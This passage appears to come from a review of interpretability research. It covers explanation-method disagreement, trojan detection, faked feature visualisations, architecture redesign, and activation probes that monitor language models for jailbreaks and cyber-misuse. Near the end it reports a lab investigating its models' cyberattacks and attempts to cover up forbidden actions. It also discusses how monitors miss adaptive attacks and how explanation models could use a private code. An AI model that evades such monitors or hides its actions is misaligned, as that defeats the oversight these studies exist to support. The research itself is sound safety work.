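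To see how people choose between explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 people, 13 from academia and 12 from industry, pairs of explanations for a network that predicts a defendant's risk score from seven features. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP in 67 per cent of the cases where it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7 per cent. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, another third were that an explanation matched their intuition, and 23 per cent were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

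Choosing an explanation method by intuition is risky when the purpose is to find faults. If a model relies on a hospital tag, an explanation that highlights bone will match a developer's expectations better than one that highlights the tag, so the developer would discard the explanation that revealed the problem.

Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best documentation, and five didn't know what to do. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent relied on arbitrary rules or had no solution, therefore refers to 12 people. The study also had no correct answers to compare participants' choices against, so it can't show how often they chose the worse explanation.

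*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with developers controlling how much. Developers would then not have to choose between methods, but methods that agree aren't necessarily faithful to the model and can miss the same fault.

### Searching for a fault without examples of it

A developer can run an attribution method only on images they have. Feature synthesis instead generates images that push the network towards a chosen output. The feature visualisation described earlier is one form of it. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on trojans, which are planted associations between a trigger and a wrong label.

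The researchers planted 12 trojans in a ResNet trained on ImageNet. With a smiley emoji pasted in, the network labeled almost any picture as a bullfrog. Other triggers changed the style of the whole picture, for example to the texture of jaguar fur. Others were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network label the picture as a cicada 31 per cent of the time. For a pasted or style trigger, altering one training image in 3,000 was enough to plant the trojan. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a developer who checked accuracy alone could easily overlook the trojans.

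The researchers tested 16 attribution methods on pictures that already contained a pasted trigger, which gave the methods an advantage, and measured how well each map matched the trigger's location. Most of the methods struggled to do better than an edge detector. The researchers also point out that somebody who has such pictures can just look at how the network labels them.

Next they tested nine synthesis methods, which had no access to pictures with the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at the generated images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The best methods generated patches that fool the network when pasted into other pictures, or searched for natural images with the same effect. Even with these methods, people chose correctly less than half of the time on average, and no method worked for the style triggers.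 Another 100 people who saw the images from all nine methods did best overall, but not by a statistically significant margin.

In this test, a weight-level method gave people less useful information than a method that searched for misleading inputs. Images generated for neurons in an inner layer helped less than images generated for the output neuron of the wrong label. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons together recognise a trigger, and that many of the neurons they visualised also responded to irrelevant things.

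The results favour synthesis for unknown faults, but the researchers didn't compare the two approaches directly. They scored attribution maps by their overlap with the trigger and synthesised images by people's answers. Participants also chose from eight options, whereas a developer wouldn't have a list of possible faults. Networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so ordinary faults may be harder to find. On the other hand, the participants were not specialists, and a developer who knows the network might interpret the images better.

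### Whether feature visualisations can be trusted

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations show anything. Their method works because a visualisation starts as random noise and never looks like a photograph. They added a small classifier that tells the two apart with 99.5 per cent accuracy and connected it to a few extra neurons. When the network sees a photograph, the altered neuron responds to feathers as before. When the classifier detects a visualisation in progress, it switches the neuron's input to one that responds to donuts, so the finished picture shows a donut.

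The researchers did this to every neuron in the last layer of an Inception network, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a second technique, they made all 512 visualisations in one layer of a ResNet nearly identical without changing its accuracy. This matters most to auditors, since a company could use these techniques to hide what its model responds to. Developers who examine their own networks have little reason to expect such manipulation.

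Ordinary networks have a milder version of the problem. If a visualisation for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same neurons across the layers as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues found that the network processes visualisations largely along different paths. A visualisation may therefore strongly activate the neuron it was made for but show little about how the network processes photographs. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a visualisation's reliability without already knowing a good deal about the network.

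They still consider feature visualisation useful for studying what a network has learned. Its pictures can suggest what a neuron responds to, and a developer can then test this on real photographs with and without the supposed feature. This gives the developer a specific suspected fault to check, which is much easier than looking for an unknown one.

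## Case reports: changing an architecture after an analysis, and what prevents it

Visualisations have also led researchers to redesign a network. AlexNet, a convolutional network, won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) set out to learn why AlexNet worked and how to improve it.

### Changing AlexNet's first layers

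Zeiler and Fergus's method shows which pattern in a photograph caused a strong activation. It keeps one activation in a layer, sets the others in that layer to zero, and runs the network's operations in reverse until it reaches the pixels.

The pictures of AlexNet's first two layers revealed two problems. Filters in the first layer responded to very fine detail or very broad patterns, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, the false patterns that come from sampling too coarsely. The researchers traced the aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4, meaning that each filter moved 4 pixels at a time. They reduced the stride to 2 and shrank the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7. In pictures of the new network, the filters were more distinct, fewer of them were dead, and the aliasing was gone.

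The new network also made fewer mistakes. Its five best guesses left out the correct label for 16.5 per cent of the validation photographs, compared with 18.1 per cent for the researchers' copy of AlexNet. The visualisations may not account for all of this improvement, because the new network also restored some connections in the middle layers that AlexNet's designers had left out when they split it across two graphics processors.

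Zeiler and Fergus also widened some layers by trial and error, without guidance from the visualisations. Widening the three middle layers lowered the error by another half a percentage point, to 16.0 per cent, which was almost a third of the improvement from the redesign. When they widened the last layers as well, the network overfitted and the error rose to 16.9 per cent.

The 2018 review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* points out that interpreting visualisations is subjective and typically done by the method's own inventors. Zeiler and Fergus had a more objective check because they retrained the network and measured its errors. The lower error shows that the new design was better, but not that the missing frequencies had made the old one worse.

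### Calculating where layers stop helping

A developer can also look for idle layers before training anything. As Richter and colleagues argued, these are the layers whose input already has a receptive field larger than the image. In a network without branches, the field after $L$ layers is

$$R(L) = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\, g_1 g_2 \cdots g_{l-1}$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filters in layer $l$ and $g_l$ is that layer's stride. For the first layer, the product of strides is 1. With 3 by 3 filters and a stride of 1, each layer adds two pixels, so the field is $1 + 2L$ after $L$ layers. For an image 32 pixels wide, it is 31 after layer 15 and 33 after layer 16. Layer 16 is the first whose field exceeds the image, but it still has something to add, because its input covers only 31 pixels. Layer 17 is the first that receives nothing new. Richter and colleagues call this the border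 layer.

A larger stride near the start brings the border layer much closer to the input. These are the results for three networks of twenty layers, all with 3 by 3 filters and 32-pixel images:

| Design | Field after $L$ layers | First field above 32 pixels | Border layer | Layers from the border on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stride 1 throughout | $1 + 2L$ | Layer 16 | 17 | 4 |
| Stride 2 in the first layer | $4L - 1$ | Layer 9 | 10 | 11 |
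| Stride 2 in the first two layers | $8L - 9$ for $L \ge 2$ | Layer 6 | 7 | 14 |

Richter and colleagues concluded that the border layer and the layers after it do not improve the prediction. If connections bypass some layers, the developer has to calculate the receptive field along the path where it grows most slowly, which puts the border layer later in the network. This adjusted calculation also predicted where probe accuracy would stop rising in two ResNets.

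The researchers then acted on this finding by replacing the border layer and everything after it with a simple classifier. They trained each shortened network ten times. Average accuracy rose in every network they tried, and the shortened networks used fewer weights and less computation.

Slowing the growth of the receptive field had a larger effect. ResNet18 shrinks the picture twice in its opening layers. Removing those two steps raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.61 to 91.95 per cent, and that of the deeper ResNet34 from 82.76 to 92.21 per cent. But ResNet18 needed 14 times as much computation per picture, because its layers had to process much larger grids.

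Enlarging the pictures to 224 pixels, as described earlier, raised ResNet18's accuracy slightly more without any change to the design, but gave the network 49 times as many pixels to process. Enlarging also helped with ImageNet photographs. Richter and colleagues shrank these to 32 pixels, and a ResNet50 trained on them reached only 28 per cent of its normal accuracy. Enlarging the shrunken photographs to 224 pixels raised this to 72 per cent, although it added no detail.

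The gains are large, but ResNet's inventors had already published the remedy, a version for CIFAR-10 with a smaller receptive field. The analysis explains why that version works better. The researchers also caution that their results probably won't carry over to most object detection, where objects vary in size and position. Photographs of furnished rooms are closer to that situation than CIFAR-10 pictures, which each show one object.

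### A graph network that did not use its depth

Pfahler and Morik found unused layers in a different kind of network, a five-layer one that sorted graphs of interacting proteins into 37 groups of species. When they traced each layer's activations back to the classes in the training data, the classes had contributed almost equally in all but the last two layers. They suspected that the network was not benefiting from its depth, so they trained a version with only one such layer. Its accuracy was 71 per cent, compared with 71.5 per cent for the original.

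The change made the network simpler but not more accurate. A developer could have learned the same thing by training the shallow version at the start, without recording every weight update, but the analysis was useful because it gave the researchers a reason to try it.

### Attention sinks in language models

In a language model, attention lets each token (a word or part of one) draw on the tokens before it. An attention head gives every available token a score $s_i$, and softmax turns the scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

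$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Researchers noticed that the first few tokens of a text often receive a disproportionate share of the attention weight, regardless of their content, and called these tokens attention sinks. The usual explanation is that softmax makes each head's weights sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. This finding is easier to act on than most findings about design because the explanation identifies the operation responsible.

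One possible remedy is to add a learned term, $e^b$, to the softmax denominator so that the weights can add up to less than 1. With four tokens that all score 0, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.25. If $b$ is 3, each gets about 0.04 and the total is only 0.17, so the head can contribute very little.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps softmax unchanged and adds a gate after it. The gate multiplies the attention head's output by learned factors that depend on the current token and are often close to zero. Models trained with such gates on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sinks. Various kinds of gate improved performance, which the paper attributes to the gates letting the layer compute more complex functions and bringing much of its output close to zero.

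The paper compared many variants of gating and then worked out why they helped. The disappearance of the sinks was one of its results, so the paper is better evidence that analysis can explain a successful design than that an analysis led to one.

### Deriving rules from thousands of designs

A developer who analyses one network learns little about how other designs would have performed. *Visual Analysis of Neural Architecture Spaces for Summarizing Design Principles* (2022) presents ArchExplorer, a tool that groups thousands of architectures by structure and shows the accuracy of each. Yuan, Liu and colleagues developed it over two years with four computer vision experts, who had been using automated search to design a classifier for an online content-tagging service.

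One of the experts explored a public collection of 15,625 small architectures and derived five rules. For example, a direct connection from input to output helps, while average-pooling layers, which average neighbouring positions, probably lower accuracy. The expert then designed a network by hand that followed all five rules. It averaged 85.4 per cent accuracy on seven sets of images, compared with 84.4 per cent for the best network from an automated search. It did no better on two of the sets, and about half of the average gain came from one set, pictures of blood cells.

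The researchers also gave these rules and three more from another collection to a search program, which skipped any design that broke them. The search took 822 GPU hours instead of 1,635 and found a slightly more accurate network.

Heatmaps helped explain one of the rules. An expert had noticed that networks with a max-pooling layer at the end did worse than those with one at the start. (Max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small area.) The researchers trained one network of each kind and compared their activation maps on 100 images. The highlighted area was imprecise in 49 per cent of the maps from the network with pooling at the end, and in 14 per cent of those from the other. This may explain why pooling at the end did worse, but the researchers' comparison of many designs had already shown which to choose.

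### What three developers wanted from a debugging tool

These cases come from people who study or design architectures. In *iNNspector*, Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024) asked three model developers how they work and what would help them. At least two had experience in both research and industry.

All three developers started with an architecture from a paper, a blog or a public code repository, adapted it, and then changed and retrained it until the results were good enough. They blamed this trial and error on a lack of guidelines, established practices and suitable tools. Only one debugged models systematically, and only occasionally, starting with questionable outputs and then checking the activations of layers and neurons. The other two continued by trial and error, switched to a new architecture, or sometimes used an explanation method on individual examples.

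The developers cared most about performance figures when assessing and comparing models. When they wanted to look inside a network, they seemed more interested in activations than in weights, probably because activations are specific to an input, so a developer can compare those for a misclassified picture with those for a correctly classified one. Some developers were satisfied with summaries, while others wanted to see the full distribution of values to look for bottlenecks or too little capacity.

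Careless mistakes frustrated the developers most. One had put a sigmoid, which only outputs values between 0 and 1, at the end of a network that was supposed to predict numbers that could fall outside that range. Another described several mistakes, including unconverted timestamps and matrix indices in the wrong order. Such mistakes are hard to notice because the program doesn't crash and the network still learns something, with results that are only somewhat worse.

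Spinner and colleagues built iNNspector for these needs. It displays a project's models as a tree that links each new version to the one it came from. The developer can open a model to see its layers, and open a layer to see its neurons and strongest weights. At each level, they can plot the underlying values or have the tool mark unusual distributions.

### iNNspector's use cases and user study

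The researchers demonstrated the tool with three scenarios based on the interviews:

| Scenario | Finding | Change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image classifier for a small device | The weights in the second layer spread out during training, while many in the third stay near zero | Rebalance the capacity of the two layers | Better performance, with no figure |
| An image generator trained with two competing losses | The variance of its inner representation is 12.38 with one balance of losses and 2.02 with another | Use the second result to guide the balance | A more regular representation |
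| A similar generator with lopsided activations | A stray ReLU removes all negative values from a layer | Delete the ReLU | Success, with no figure |

Only the first scenario concerns a layer's size. Its developer interprets the distributions as a sign of a bottleneck in the second layer, but such distributions can have other causes, including the learning rate. The third scenario is more convincing because the fault is visible in the model's structure and has an obvious fix.

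Four people then tried the tool in sessions of about two hours. Three specialised in deep learning, and the fourth had used it during his studies. They worked through the first two scenarios in 22 to 40 minutes and all reached the intended conclusions, with help from the researchers if they had questions. In the third scenario, they received the faulty model and the repaired one and had to say what had changed and why it helped. They found the difference but did not see a major improvement. Spinner and colleagues suggest that both models produced images too blurry for the repair to show.

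All four participants said the tool greatly simplified access to the data from their experiments, and three said they would probably use it in their work. Three also asked for a confusion matrix, which the tool lacked. A confusion matrix contains no information about a model's layers. One participant worried about mental overload because the tool shows so much at once.

The study can't show that iNNspector helps people design better networks. The researchers had trained all the models in advance, so no participant turned a finding into a new design and measured the result. The study also had no comparison group using ordinary tools, and participants relied on memory to compare iNNspector with their usual way of working.

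### How researchers evaluate visual tools

Weak evaluations are common in this field. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) examined 52 papers on interactive visual tools for machine learning. In 27 of them, someone acted on what the tool revealed, for example by relabeling data or removing a layer. This was an outside expert in 15 papers and one of the tool's inventors in the other 12. Another 15 papers only described what a user could do, and 10 described no action. Nineteen of the 52 papers described or measured the effect of an action on the model.

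Only two of the 52 papers gave model design as the main reason for involving people. Nearly half were about interpreting or assessing a model. It is therefore hard to tell from these papers whether the tools help anyone choose an architecture.

Subramonyam and Hullman also criticise the choice of experts and data. Several papers consulted a few experts during development and then asked the same people to evaluate the result. Many used famous datasets whose patterns were already well known, so a tool could appear successful by confirming them. To show that a tool usually helps, and not only that it can, researchers would need more cases and a comparison with what experts achieve without it.

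iNNspector appeared after this survey and has several of the same weaknesses. Two of its four test users had taken part in the interviews that shaped it, and all its models were trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* and the work by Richter and colleagues are stronger in this respect, because they compare trained networks with and without the change.

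### No rule from finding to fix

Researchers have documented most of the obstacles to acting on a finding about architecture, but have rarely tested how much each one hinders developers. The best-documented obstacle is that a finding often doesn't indicate what to change. One of the developers interviewed for *iNNspector* complained of a lack of "leverage points" for improving a model. Similarly, the developer in an earlier section suspected that a model needed an "architectural leap" but had no idea what it should be.

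*Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* notes the same gap in the research literature, where earlier studies of receptive fields suggested using them to improve designs but gave no concrete way to do so reliably. It offers a method for recommending changes to the number of layers, or to the number and position of the steps that shrink the image.

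Even with such a method, the developer has to choose which change to make. A developer who finds unproductive layers in ResNet18 can delete layers, which saves computation, or remove the early downsampling steps, which improves accuracy but requires much more computation. Richter and colleagues call their approach a heuristic because the best compromise depends on the application. A developer who finds that stools mislead the room classifier has fewer options, and most of them involve collecting or editing pictures.

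### The cost of retraining and the loss of pretrained weights

Training a single network can take days. Zeiler and Fergus's network took 12 days to train on one graphics processor in 2013. Yuan and colleagues estimated that fully training each candidate in one of their searches would take about 60 hours, and the whole search nearly 50,000 hours, so they trained each candidate only briefly.

Correcting the data also means training again, but the developer can usually start from the existing weights. A new architecture may make those weights unusable. For example, the weights of an 11 by 11 filter don't fit a 7 by 7 filter. Deleting the last layers is less of a problem, because the developer can keep the earlier layers' weights.

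Pretrained weights can greatly improve accuracy on a small dataset. Zeiler and Fergus kept all but the last layer of their ImageNet network fixed and trained a new final layer to recognize 101 kinds of object from 30 pictures of each. This took 17 minutes and gave an accuracy of 86.5 per cent. The same architecture trained from random weights on the same pictures reached 46.5 per cent. A developer with a small dataset who changes the architecture therefore risks losing far more accuracy than a better design is likely to gain, unless someone has already pretrained the new design.

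All three developers interviewed in Spinner and colleagues' study reused existing designs, as did several in the data attribution studies described earlier. Fear of losing pretrained weights may stop them from acting on an analysis, but this is an inference, since none of the interviewers asked about it. People who build on a closed language model cannot change its architecture at all.

### Trial and error and automated search

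Trial and error is a documented habit among Spinner and colleagues' interviewees and the experts who would have tried several architectures for the room classifier. It can replace analysis because a developer who finds idle layers with a probe still has to train a shorter network, and one with the resources for that run may skip the probe.

Automated search trains and compares many designs without a person choosing each one. Other methods adjust part of the design during training. *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* lists three that learn how much to shrink the image at each stage, so nobody has to calculate a receptive field.

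The claim that these alternatives reduce the demand for explanation is again an inference. ArchExplorer suggests that they can also work together, since the experts' rules halved the resources the search needed. However, deriving the rules took expertise, and the experts expected junior developers to take longer.

### Specialised tools and missing records

Many analysis tools work only for one type of network or task. Of the tools Subramonyam and Hullman surveyed, 20 were for convolutional networks and eight for recurrent ones, an older design for text and other sequences. Some could handle only 20 or 100 classes. The receptive-field calculation applies to convolutional networks, and Pfahler and Morik's method does not yet work for transformers. General tools provide less detail. One participant in the *iNNspector* study said that developers must either build low-level tools themselves or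 use TensorBoard, a common program for monitoring training, which offers only "very general statistical evaluations".

Some methods also need records that developers don't normally keep. The three developers tracked model versions with file names, folders, notebooks and scripts. iNNspector stored about 70 gigabytes for the 18 small models in its demonstrations. Pfahler and Morik's method needed 1.9 terabytes for the protein network and made training take 54 per cent longer. For a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, it needed 1.5 terabytes, and training took about five and a half times as long.

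These requirements probably discourage use, but they can't fully explain it. Calculating a receptive field requires no logs, no access to activations and no training. If such requirements were the main obstacle, developers of convolutional networks should at least do this calculation, but none of the interview studies described so far mentions anyone who does.

### Awareness and interest

Developers may not know that such methods exist. None of the 18 people interviewed about the room classifier mentioned linear probes, though some may have known about them and not thought to bring them up.

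Lack of interest can also prevent such changes. Spinner and colleagues asked their interviewees whether they would like to inspect individual neurons, for instance to choose the size of the random input from which a GAN, a type of image generator, produces its pictures. The developers preferred to rely on experience and established practice, and one answered, "in a GAN, always use 100." Spinner and colleagues consider this guesswork that may leave a design's potential unexplored. For the developer, a default that has worked before takes no extra effort, and an analysis might only confirm it.

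### Who can act on a finding about design

In these cases, the people who changed an architecture were free to choose it, train it from scratch and compare it with the old one. Zeiler and Fergus were university researchers trying to beat the best result on ImageNet. Richter and colleagues used small images so that they could train many networks. The experts in Yuan and colleagues' study came closest to ordinary product development, but they specialized in computer vision and had enough computing power for automated search.

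With large language models, far fewer teams can act on a finding about architecture, because few organisations can train a model on 3.5 trillion tokens, let alone train it again to test a different form of attention. Such a finding can still affect many products, since everyone who builds on the finished model benefits from a better design without having to know about attention sinks.

Whether a developer can change an architecture depends as much on the size of the network as on the developer's job. Pfahler and Morik's protein network took up 7 megabytes, and one pass through its training data took less than five minutes. A developer with a network that small can test a suspicion about its depth without a large budget or a team of architecture specialists.

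## Case reports from language model laboratories

Laboratories that train large language models have the weights and can record any activation, so they could use every method described so far. Some also redesign their networks, for example by adding the gates that removed attention sinks. But their recent case reports on explanation methods are mostly about behaviour. Their researchers want to know whether a request is harmful, why a model gave a certain answer, or what it learned from a stage of training. They usually respond to a problem by monitoring the model, correcting the data or training further, probably because a new design would require them to repeat an enormous training run.

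### Sparse autoencoders against a linear probe

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of sparse autoencoders, a method in which the laboratory had invested heavily. Nobody knows which concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check an autoencoder's dictionary of concepts against a correct one. The team reasoned that a good dictionary should at least help with a task people already care about.

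The researchers chose the task of recognising when a user asks for help with something harmful. They used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with about nine billion weights. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, which are texts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. They also put harmful-looking text inside harmless instructions, such as a request to count the words in that text. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with different jailbreaks and harmless instructions.

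The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A linear probe on one layer scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

A detector based on a single entry in an autoencoder's dictionary could not fit even the training prompts. A detector using about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a detector with only a few readable entries should have less opportunity to learn spurious correlations. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

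Part of the reason is that an autoencoder's reconstruction loses information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the original activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers could not tell whether the autoencoder had also failed to learn the concept of harmful intent, or whether the model has no such single concept.

### A fault in the prompts

The autoencoders did help the researchers find a fault in their data. In an early version of the test, one of the best entries for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked and found that the harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a detector could have scored well by recognising questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. The cleaner data also helped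 the linear probe, so the final scores understate what the autoencoders contributed.

Although the method examines activations, it led the researchers to a finding about data, and they edited the prompts in response. Smith and colleagues point out that a developer could even use one model's autoencoder to check data intended for another model.

A simpler method might have found the same fault. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders initially looked promising for identifying spurious correlations and poor data, but that they could get similar results without them, for example by looking up the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers recall that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once the team tried hard to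 find a strong alternative.

Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting biology-related misuse. Their detector took each entry's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, so it could pick up evidence scattered through a long text. Smith and colleagues gained little from this, perhaps because their model gathers the relevant information at the end of the prompt. They gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority but kept the tool for exploring unexplained failures. Laboratories have an interest in presenting their own tools favourably, so the team's negative result about a method it helped develop is more credible than a positive one would be.

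### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with other methods on two tasks. The first was to detect whether a text contained a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The second, steering, was to make a model work the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. The researchers tested two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 500 concepts per layer from a public list of autoencoder entries. Methods that learn from labels had 144 examples per concept.

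A language model graded each steered answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with 2 for the concept, 2 for fluency and 1 for following the instruction scores 1.5. If any grade is 0, the overall score is 0, as when the model talks about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question.

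| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | Not tested |

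Difference in means is the simplest method that uses activations. It takes the average activation over texts with the concept, subtracts the average over texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. Prompting needs no access to activations. For detection, the researchers asked a language model whether the concept was present, and for steering they added an instruction to include the concept.

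The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, so a direction that shows what the activations contain may not change what the model does. The autoencoders had the same problem. When the researchers used the labeled examples to choose a better entry for each concept, detection rose to 0.917 but steering fell slightly, to 0.157. Integrated gradients did worse than guessing at detection, although developers don't normally use it for that.

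The detection scores may overstate performance on ordinary text. A language model wrote the examples that contained each concept, and a method that only counted words reached 0.914, so many of the examples probably contained telltale words.

Wu and colleagues accept that the autoencoders' poor results are at least partly due to the labels on their entries. A language model generated these labels, and they often describe single words instead of broader ideas. If an entry's label is wrong, steering with it will bring the wrong concept into the answer.

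### A partial rebuttal

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested whether better labels would help. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their own posts. If an entry was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", they gave it that label. They kept the 50 best matches for each website and layer, and chose the steering strength separately for each entry.

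On several of the websites, the autoencoders then steered about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, but still not as well as prompting. The labels described the entries' effects on the model's answers well, even when the researchers chose entries only by how closely they matched the tags.

However, the researchers chose entries that already matched a tag, so the results show how well good entries can steer a model, but not that the dictionary has a good entry for whatever concept a developer needs. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering "controlled damage" to a model and consider it less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm what an entry represents.

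### Probes for monitoring Gemini

Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well linear probes worked and expected them to be useful for monitoring large models cheaply. A laboratory can already monitor requests with a second language model, but this could double the cost of running the first. A probe costs much less because it uses activations that the first model already computes.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Plain linear probes failed on long prompts because they averaged token scores over the whole prompt, which hid short harmful passages. For example, if 50 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt formed a harmful request and scored 10 each, while the rest scored 0, the average would be about 0.0006, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

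The researchers' preferred probe computes a weighted average of the scores in every window of ten consecutive tokens, using learned weights, and takes the highest average. In the example, a window inside the harmful request would score 10 no matter how long the rest of the prompt was. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers asked to classify the same prompts.

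| Error | Linear probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks with known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms on short, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
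| False alarms on other short, harmless prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Overall weighted error | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The overall error gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts, since these would affect the most users. By this measure the preferred probe was nearly as good as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. The researchers also combined the two, sending a prompt to Gemini only if the probe was uncertain. When they sent 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini, the combination had a lower error than either alone, though the margins of error are wide.

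In this case, the researchers solved a problem by changing the probe's architecture rather than Gemini's. Because probes are small, they could train each design 100 times from different random starting weights. The best design reduced the typical error about 13 times as much as choosing the best of the 100 runs did. An automated search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to improve programs, found a design that did about as well as the researchers' own.

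Google has since deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini. The error rates in the table come from test prompts, so they don't measure how many attacks the deployed probes catch. Kramár and colleagues warn that their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting their prompts.

### A probe that reads every token

Reflection AI built a more elaborate probe for its model Beam, which has 501 billion weights. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the probe as a network with about 350,000 weights that reads Beam's activations at every token. It keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each score also depends on earlier messages.

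The researchers divided conversations into chunks, had a language model label each chunk as harmful or harmless, and trained the probe on those labels. A harmful request may be followed by a refusal, and a probe trained with one label for the whole conversation could learn to flag both. With chunk labels, the probe should raise its score for the request and lower it for the refusal. It can also flag a harmful answer while Beam is still writing it.

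The researchers set the probe to flag at most 5 per cent of a set of difficult harmless conversations. It detected 93.1 per cent of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7 per cent for a monitor that used another language model, Kimi K3, to read the text. The comparison may favour the probe, which was trained on over a million chunks labelled the same way as the test data. The 93.1 per cent also measures agreement with a language model's labels rather than those of human experts.

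In a second test, the researchers replayed attacks on Beam that the security company Gray Swan had collected. The probe reduced the share that succeeded from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. An attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response. Because these were recordings, the attackers could not adapt to the probe. Running the probe on one additional graphics processor reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6 per cent with 64 simultaneous users.

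Both monitors show that developers can use information in a model's activations without fully understanding how the model works. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that people often produce explanations and then discard them without acting on them. A monitor avoids this problem because the developer decides in advance what happens when the score is too high, such as blocking the answer. But a high score only means that the activations resemble those from harmful conversations, so developers need other methods to investigate why the model complied.

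### From complete explanation to safety work

Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems, using experiments to measure its progress. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing what happens in a model at different levels of detail.

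One reason Lindsey gives for the change is that models may increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text could miss misbehaviour. Another is that Anthropic needs to investigate incidents, including its models' cyberattacks on real people and systems and their attempts to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was representing internally when it acted, which its written answer may not reveal.

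A newer method translates activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model they want to study. The first copy learns to describe an activation vector $h$ in words, and the second learns to turn the description back into a vector $\hat h$. Training rewards the pair for making $\hat h$ close to $h$, so the description has to contain information about the activation. The entries of a sparse autoencoder also contain such information, but a person has to work out what each entry means, whereas they can read the description directly.

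Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or understandable, so the pair could develop a private code or write a plausible sentence with some false details. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models, and they checked their main findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt.

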